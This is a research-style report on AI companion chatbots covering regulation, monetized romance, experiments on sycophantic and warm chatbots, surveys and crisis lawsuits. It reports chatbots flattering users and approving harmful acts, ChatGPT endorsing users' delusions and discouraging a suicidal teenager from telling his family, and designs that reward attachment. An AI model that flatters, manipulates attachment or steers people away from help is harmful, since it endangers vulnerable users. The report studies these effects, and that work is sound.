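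Biedscheid treated chatbots differently from feeds. He agreed that infinite scroll and autoplay help make the apps addictive but did not restrict them, partly because doing so could conflict with the First Amendment and with Section 230's protections for user posts. He raised neither obstacle in the paragraphs on chatbots. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, had suggested a possible reason when she told Horwitz that allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Biedscheid did not state that reasoning himself, and a higher court could disagree.

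The order is also narrow. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) points out that it covers only New Mexico and sets Meta no deadline. The judge excluded WhatsApp, where Meta also offers chatbots. The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond, and KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the company will appeal.

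Meta's later settlement with other states covers far more teenagers, but its main terms concern feeds. *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (ABC News, 2026) lists no rule about chatbots among the changes. The settlement exempts direct messages from the two-hour daily limit and the overnight block. This makes sense for messages from a parent, but Meta puts its chatbots in the same inboxes. If chatbot conversations count as direct messages, a teenager could continue them during the overnight block.

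### Romance as a paid feature

Replika sold romance more openly than Meta did. Its former head of AI, Artem Rodichev, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common. Demand for erotic messages was therefore already established before the app began charging for them.

In March 2023, a month after Replika removed erotic chat, its chief executive said the app had about 250,000 paying subscribers among 2 million users. A plan at $69.99 a year let subscribers make the chatbot a romantic partner. If every subscriber had paid that price, subscriptions would have brought in about $17.5 million a year. One paying user in eight is a high share for a consumer app, and higher than ChatGPT's one in twelve. But the plan also included features such as voice calls, so the figures don't measure how many people were paying for romance.

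In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added a companion called Ani to its Grok app. She is an animated young woman in the style of Japanese cartoons, and Musk announced her as a feature for paying subscribers. Ani has an affection score that rises and falls with the conversation. At higher scores, she behaves more sexually and wears more revealing clothes.

Ani's affection score makes the relationship a game with levels. Replika's customers could buy romance on the first day, but Ani's have to earn it by talking to her, so the design directly rewards engagement. A subscriber who has spent weeks raising the score also has something to lose by cancelling. That this increases subscriptions is only an assumption, because the same subscription pays for Grok's other features.

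### OpenAI's reversals on adult content

OpenAI first confronted the subject as a supplier to Replika, which in 2020 was among the developers that paid to use its language model. Replika's popularity during the pandemic led OpenAI's safety and policy researchers to examine it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

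Employees then argued in memos and on Slack about companionship and emotional manipulation. Some, including Krueger, thought it too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others said that adults should be free to do as they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

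Intimacy appeared in OpenAI's own products despite the ban. In May 2024 the company livestreamed a demonstration of a more human voice for ChatGPT, and the voice became so flirtatious that staff cut the sound. Outside testers with early access to the voice thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the tests ended. Chatbots can have this effect without erotic content, so a rule about explicit words covers only part of the problem.

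In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company promised to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica affects wellbeing, but it had already decided to offer the feature.

Altman made the announcement while users were complaining that GPT-5 was cold, and in the same month as Nick Turley's "Code Orange" memo about competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI's plan for erotica alongside its goal of 5% more daily users, but they do not report that the memo mentioned adult content. Their reporting therefore does not establish that OpenAI planned erotica to meet that goal.

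OpenAI missed its target of launching erotic chats in ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, a date reported by TechSpot. In late March, after two delays, it shelved the plan indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it was concentrating on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app, Sora. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that the company also wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

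The investors' objections suggest that commercial pressure doesn't always favour intimacy. Sexual content might bring in subscribers, but it can also put off employers, advertisers and regulators, and OpenAI has more to lose from that than a small companion app does. Since adult mode never launched, nobody can measure which effect would have been larger.

In September 2026, OpenAI's plan to allow adult content in ChatGPT still had no launch date, and the chatbot continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a stricter version for every user OpenAI identifies as under 18. This version bars romantic language and any suggestion that the chatbot has feelings.

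### The arguments over allowing it

Supporters of adult content appeal to users' freedom. Altman said he wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and told critics that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). Zuckerberg reportedly made a similar case inside Meta, asking for choice and less censorship. On this view, a company that refuses to offer such content imposes its own taste on people who can read erotic novels or watch pornography without asking anyone.

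They also argue that companionship meets a real need. Someone with nobody else to talk to may have no partner other than an artificial one. In the podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more, perhaps fifteen. When Replika's users protested, some said they needed their companions to manage suicidal tendencies.

Critics' first concern is children. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Zuckerberg about chatbots as early as September 2023, told Meta in a letter after the Reuters report that it "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". The letter cites a survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot at least once. Most supporters of adult content also want to exclude minors, so much of this disagreement is about whether age checks work. Even a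 small error rate could let many minors through at ChatGPT's scale. For example, if 50 million of its weekly users were under 18 and a check wrongly passed one in twenty, 2.5 million minors would get through.

Dependence would remain a problem even with perfect age checks. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on objectors' fear that OpenAI's plan could "encourage unhealthy attachments to AI systems". Krueger similarly sees a risk in training chatbots to keep people coming back at all. Both sides can cite the users who protested when Replika began charging. Their distress suggests that the companions mattered to them, but also that they had come to depend on a product whose terms a company could change overnight.

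The argument that adults should be free to choose is weakest when a company charges for affection itself. An adult who buys an erotic novel knows the price and owns the book, but someone who uses a free companion learns the price of intimacy only after becoming attached, when leaving is hardest. Ani's subscribers also have to spend hours talking to the character to get that intimacy. A company could meet this objection and still sell adult content if it stated the full price before the first conversation and did not make affection depend on payment or time spent.

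## Controlled experiments on people who use flattering or warm chatbots

A company profits from a chatbot's flattery only if flattered users come back. To test whether they do, and whether flattery leaves them worse off, researchers have randomly assigned volunteers to different versions of a chatbot and compared the groups afterwards. Some of these experiments lasted a few minutes and others a month. Most compare one kind of chatbot with another, so the results depend heavily on what the comparison group used.

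### One conversation about a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, approve of what a user has done or plans to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, human answers approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate averaged 48 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also approved of 47% of statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

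The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, appears to be the average of these three results, which would make it a gap in percentage points rather than a ratio. All the rates exclude replies that took no clear side.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group scored.

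| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Likelihood of returning for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, people's belief that they were right averaged about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the other one. Their willingness to apologise or make amends averaged about 4.4 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.9 with the other. These effects were smaller than in the imagined conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Half of the messages from the sycophantic groups contained an apology or admission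 of fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

One of the experiments varied warmth separately from sycophancy. A friendly, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would probably not remove the effect. People trusted replies labelled as AI less than replies labelled as human, but both shifted their judgment by about the same amount.

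The main weakness of the experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from flattery making people surer of themselves, from criticism making them less sure, or from both. In the live chats, nobody independent judged who was to blame either, so some participants may have been right to stand firm.

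*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which Cheng and Lee also worked on, includes a test with 1,099 people. One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from those in the table, but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the gap.

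### Three weeks of personal advice

The same paper reports five main experiments, all using versions of GPT-4o. In the first, people wanted emotional support and recognition much more from those close to them than from an AI. In the second, a sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than a neutral one, but its advice seemed no more informative. In the third, people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected that making that person understand would take slightly more effort, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further.

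The fourth experiment tested whether such expectations build up. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks about doubtful choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, where the researchers expected flattery to make the most difference.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so in a random pair with one person from each group, the person who used the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if there were no effect.

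Time spent with other people did not change, and neither did how well participants felt other people understood them. But the chatbot compared more favorably with other people when it was sycophantic. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt that other people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points, while the gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. If this explanation is right, their friends seemed worse only in comparison with the chatbot.

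The finding on satisfaction needs some caution because the researchers preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They also could compare only the two chatbots, since people without a chatbot completed surveys at the start and end but gave no weekly ratings. The neutral chatbot might therefore have raised satisfaction a little, rather than the sycophantic one lowering it. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between the chatbot groups, and the effects on the main outcomes were no stronger in people with weak social networks, who might seem most at risk.

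In the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance, so launching only the most popular version would give almost half of these users a chatbot they did not choose. Those who picked the sycophantic one tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

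### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a chatbot at five levels of friendliness. They set the level with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters made it joke more, express emotions, describe experiences it had never had and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model formal and distant. The five strengths ran from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Users could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner, as they might have if a written instruction had set it.

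In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or British politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Relationship-seeking minus cold | How it changed over the month |
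|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is engaging | +7.4 | The lead shrank from about 11 points to 4 |
| The chatbot is helpful | +0.2, no reliable difference | Steady |
| It understands me | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with the relationship-seeking versions |
| I feel sad when our conversations end | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with the relationship-seeking versions |
| I intend to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

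Users found the version with a relationship-seeking strength of +0.5 the most engaging and also became most attached to it. Engagement and attachment were both lower at full strength, possibly because a machine that claimed a life history put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found a trend towards relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.28. If a developer made such a model friendlier and kept the changes that users rated as more engaging, the model would move towards the strength at which users became most attached.

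Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and a gap between the two can be a sign of dependence, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but enjoys them less. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern. The appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots faded over the twenty sessions, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. But most of that growth came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and sadness also grew with the cold versions.

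The researchers also looked for the pattern in individuals and found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because 25% would have shown the pattern if wanting and liking had each risen or fallen by the toss of a coin. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics, there was one more for every 11 people. The pattern is a trend over four weeks, not a diagnosis of addiction.

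Because people may misreport their feelings, the team also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those who had reported more sadness were more likely to do so. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were twice those of 1,506 people in another study who had used a chatbot only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, but relationship-seeking chatbots as a whole did not get reliably more goodbyes than cold ones.

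Conversations with the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale, but this advantage also shrank. After a month, the groups did not differ in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The trial was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes.

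These results do not support the idea that a warm chatbot makes the average adult unwell within a month, but they also show no lasting benefit that would justify the attachment. Five to ten minutes a day is much less than a devoted companion-app user might spend.

### What OpenAI and MIT randomised

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a month-long trial of ChatGPT users that did not randomise how much people used it, though many people cite the trial as evidence that heavy use causes loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in detail in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. A companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, summarises the trial and adds a survey and an analysis of usage logs.

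The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a professional voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and could use it for longer. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. With so many dropouts, the groups could have become less comparable.

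In an October 2025 revision of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the chatbot versions and topics they assigned. The first version of the paper, from March, was more favourable to voice, reporting that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. If an engaging voice makes people talk longer, though, this adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. Participants as a whole became less lonely but also socialised less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT.

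People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse. The 10% of participants who spent the most time on it socialised less by the end and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. Across all participants, time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Even the heaviest use was modest. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a 2025 critique of the trial's first version by Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, notes that participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and that nobody averaged as much as 28.

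Ophir and colleagues argue that distress may have led people to use the chatbot more, instead of the reverse. In their example, a very lonely participant, Jonny, improves a great deal but is still lonelier than most people at the end, so his heavy use looks harmful. The example is not convincing, because the analysis adjusted for each person's initial loneliness, and Jonny would count as doing better than expected. But their broader objection holds, because adjusting for first-day scores does not account for later events. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may both talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people. Ophir and colleagues also warn that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

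Comparisons without random assignment can be misleading, as the usage logs show. OpenAI ran automated classifiers on about 400,000 conversations to detect emotional cues, such as affectionate language or seeking support. Most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which assigned voice at random, voice users showed no clear increase in emotional cues. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice.

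They also followed about 6,000 of the heaviest voice users. Most rarely triggered the classifiers, but for a small number the cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the cues declined or held steady for most users and increased for a minority. In a pop-up survey with 4,076 responses, heavy voice users were slightly more likely than randomly chosen users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. Among users whom the researchers could match to their conversations, ChatGPT used pet names in 11.2% of conversations with those who strongly agreed that it was a friend and 0.8% with those who strongly disagreed. The pet names may have encouraged users to see ChatGPT as a friend, or users who already did may have asked for them.

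An average over 981 volunteers could easily miss harm to so few people. An experiment that paid a random half of heavy users to use chatbots less would be more likely to find it.

### Experiments that found benefits

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Their loneliness was significantly lower than a control group's on four of the seven days. The control group also became less lonely as the week went on, so part of the improvement would have happened anyway. The researchers asked other participants to predict the relief, and their predictions were close to what users experienced. This is some evidence that people know what they are getting, at least in the short term.

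PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a similar benefit from talking to Replika, which is marketed as a "friend who always listens".

Longer trials that gave the comparison group another activity have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks while another played word games. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health, a measure of relationships and social life. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, contrary to critics' fears that they would withdraw from people. The trial had only 183 participants, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so it could have missed a small effect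 in either direction. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

These results are compatible if talking to a chatbot relieves loneliness for about an hour but, over several weeks, relieves it no more than another pleasant daily activity does. Someone with nothing else to do that evening may still benefit.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the effect of giving up AI, as economists had done with Facebook. Of 625 AI users, 306 gave up AI for two weeks. Their loneliness fell more than that of the people who kept using it, and they had more social contact. The effect on loneliness was small (a coefficient of −0.099), and the evidence for it is not strong. The p-value was 0.028, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if giving up AI did nothing.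 Because the researchers tested two main outcomes, a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.025. The trial also covered AI use in general, much of it for work, so it does not show that flattery or warmth was responsible.

### Stated intentions and real retention

None of these experiments measured retention. The most quoted substitute is a finding by Cheng and colleagues that people were 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot. In the live chats, the average rating of how likely people were to return rose from about 4.7 to 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, which does not mean that 13% more people would return. The percentage also depends on how the scale is numbered, and would be about 17% if the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6.

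An intention stated after one conversation may also fade. The relationship-seeking chatbots lost 62% of their lead in engagingness over twenty sessions. A month after a single session, Kirk and colleagues found no reliable effect on people's intentions to seek AI companionship. Daily use for a month did raise those intentions, so the effect seems to need repeated use to last.

Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial could use ChatGPT for longer than the required five minutes, but most did little more than the minimum. The tenth who used it longest had most often been assigned the engaging voice with no set topic. This is consistent with the idea that a more engaging manner increases use, but the group included only about 98 people, all of whom expected $100 for finishing the trial.

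Company tests come closer to measuring real retention, but their results conflict. OpenAI employees said that users returned more often to the flattering HH version of GPT-4o. At Chai, the version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Stated intentions are therefore reasonable evidence that people like sycophantic chatbots at first, but a poor basis for estimating how many will still use one on day 30. Researchers could measure that cheaply by leaving participants' accounts open after the payments stop and counting how many log in.

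## Surveys, usage records and case reports of heavy use

None of the experiments on chatbot users lasted much longer than a month, and most participants chatted for only a few minutes a day. Evidence about people who use chatbots heavily for a year or more comes mainly from surveys, company records, news reports and court filings. These people were not randomly assigned to use chatbots, so they may have differed from other people before they started.

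### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Participants rated six statements about their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, social support and sense of belonging. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study.

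The 11.8% of users who named companionship as their main reason for using the app scored about half a point lower on a seven-point wellbeing scale than others who used it as intensively. Companionship extended beyond this group, since 51% of users described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". On this broader measure, the gap was about a third of a point.

More intensive use overall was associated with higher wellbeing. But the intensity scale, which the researchers adapted from one for Facebook, measures pride in using chatbots as well as frequency of use, so the association may only mean that cheerful people are more enthusiastic about a product they like. Among those who shared their chats, intensity had no clear link with wellbeing.

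Zhang and colleagues also report that the wellbeing gap between companionship users and others was wider among intensive users. This was because more intensive use went with higher wellbeing among people with other motives, by 0.30 points per standard deviation, but made almost no difference among companionship users. Companionship users who disclosed more about themselves scored lower, by 0.30 points per standard deviation. Both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason, and neither was reliable when the researchers identified companionship from users' own descriptions.

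Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) claims more than these results support. It quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether anyone had become lonelier. The article also links intense use by people with small social networks to poor wellbeing, but in the preprint, intensive users with small networks reported higher wellbeing than light users with equally small ones.

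### Reverse causation

Unhappy people may seek company from a chatbot, so a survey can link companionship use to unhappiness even if the app didn't cause it. Suppose that 200 of an app's 1,000 users are lonely and that the app has no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely users and a tenth of the others use it for companionship, 56% of the companionship users will be lonely, compared with 12% of the rest.

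Heavy use and low wellbeing can also share a cause, and the interviews in *Engagement-Optimized Care* suggest that a lack of other support is one. Several of the 18 participants had turned to chatbots because they had lost their insurance, faced long waiting lists or could not afford therapy. Others did not want to burden their friends. Most participants had begun with work or school tasks and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. Someone who loses a job may also lose their therapist, and then become both more distressed and more reliant on ChatGPT.

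Studies that follow people over time can account for how happy each person was at the start. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Its results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that this may make them lonelier. If both are true, chatbots do some harm, but a one-time survey would overstate it.

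### Character.AI users a year later

In September 2026 much of the same team published a longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They found that early use had a small indirect link with lower wellbeing, through continued use, but no reliable direct link.

People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively than average at the start were still about 0.43 standard deviations above average a year later. At that point, each standard deviation of use was associated with wellbeing about 0.07 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier. Multiplying the two figures gives an indirect link of about −0.03 between initial use and later wellbeing, equivalent to a drop from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 49th. The indirect links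 for companionship and for disclosing personal matters were both −0.02.

The direct link is the connection between early use and later wellbeing that remains after the model accounts for continued use. The estimates were −0.03 to −0.04, about as large as the indirect links but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study does not rule out a direct link. The evidence for the indirect links isn't strong either, with p-values between 0.025 and 0.048.

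A bigger difficulty is that the researchers measured continued use and later wellbeing in the same survey. As in the OpenAI and MIT trial, events after the first survey could have both increased use and lowered wellbeing, and the drop in wellbeing would then appear in the model as an effect of continued use. The study's explanation, that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with others, has the same problem. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen.

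About 63% of participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The most intensive users, who mattered most to the study, were the least likely to return. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropouts, but it cannot account for differences they did not measure.

Of the people who took the second survey, 108 had stopped using the app. Each standard deviation increase in early intensity of use nearly doubled the odds that a person was still using it, but using it mainly for companionship made no clear difference. This bears on companies' incentives because it suggests that people who come for company are no easier to retain than people who come for fun.

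### OpenAI's estimates of distress and attachment

Surveys of about a thousand people can provide little information about rare problems, but OpenAI can search the conversations of hundreds of millions. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of ChatGPT's then roughly 800 million weekly users showed signs of three problems in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
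|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so adding the numbers would count them more than once. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and analysed a sample of conversations. Its guide to emotional reliance covers signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so heavy use alone does not qualify.

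OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms from its detection system to catch enough real cases. When a problem is rare, even a very low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 560,000 people, 320,000 correctly and 240,000 wrongly, and miss another 80,000 who do show signs. OpenAI's post does not give the system's real error rates.

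The estimates also do not show what caused the distress. They would include a person who was already manic when they asked ChatGPT for help, but miss a deluded person who asked only about recipes. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, so it can be far higher than the 0.07% figure without contradicting it.

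OpenAI could learn more about causes by comparing these rates between the versions of ChatGPT it already assigns at random in A/B tests. A test with about a million users on each version would usually detect a fall from 0.07% to 0.06%.

The same shares of today's 1.2 billion weekly users would be 840,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with heightened attachment. But OpenAI has replaced its default model since it estimated those shares, and it warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

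### Crisis cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact national security agencies.

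Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and later talked to it about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. He died in April 2025. After his parents sued OpenAI that August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Cases like these can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it might come about. In several of them, a chatbot kept endorsing a false or dangerous idea over a long conversation, and in Raine's it also discouraged him from turning to people who could have helped. Chat logs make this easier to establish than for most products, because investigators can read exactly what the chatbot wrote and see whether an idea came from the user or the chatbot. They could also send the same messages to a less sycophantic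 model and compare its replies, but that would not show what the person would have done after reading them.

The cases cannot show how common such harm is. Reporters hear from people who come forward, so the true number could be close to 50 or many times higher. Some crises would have happened without a chatbot. If one person in 10,000 has a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, that would include 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, some of whom would be talking to ChatGPT at the time.

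Doctors have also published case reports. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reviews 35 sources and proposes that users and chatbots can enter a "delusional feedback loop". The review looked for symptoms that appeared around the time of chatbot use, but this timing could be coincidental.

### Lawsuits

OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits in November 2025. By December 1, 2026, it faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of them, a Lebanese father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide.

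Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble the states' social media claims against Meta, which the company settled in August. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the complaints should not count as eight independent judgments about ChatGPT.

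Character.AI settled five lawsuits in January 2026 that alleged its chatbot had contributed to teenagers' suicides. It filed for bankruptcy in October, citing legal and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026) reports that the company plans to sell its app and data, including users' private conversations, to a newly formed company for $32 million.

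*ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app maker, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026. Moen found only one substantive ruling, from May 2025. The lawsuits are therefore still mostly allegations, and lawyers choose which messages to quote in a complaint. A trial could provide better evidence about engagement if it made public the test results and launch decisions behind a chatbot's behaviour, as the New Mexico case did with Meta's internal messages. Character.AI settled five lawsuits that could have produced such evidence at trial.

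### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Some researchers describe the heaviest chatbot use as addiction. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that research led by doctoral student Karen Shen found that some people develop addictive patterns of use that affect their daily lives. The researchers suggest that chatbots' ability to grant almost any request instantly encourages these patterns, and that chatbot design may contribute to them.

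In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) dispute the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Critics of the label say there is too little evidence that users suffer negative consequences or have trouble functioning. Shen's findings include descriptions of such users, which partly addresses the criticism, but like other case evidence they do not show how many there are.

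Much of the disagreement is about measurement. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues found in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* that researchers often borrow their criteria from work on gaming, social media and other behavioural addictions. These include salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (they need more of it) and withdrawal (they feel bad without it). A programmer who thinks about an assistant all day, uses it more every month and gets irritable when it is down could seem to meet all three, yet still work and sleep well. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, so researchers have no agreed threshold to separate this programmer from someone who has stopped seeing friends.

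Most of the studies are also weak. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of dependence and related ideas, and rated the evidence from 16 as weaker and from six as moderate. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might rate them differently.

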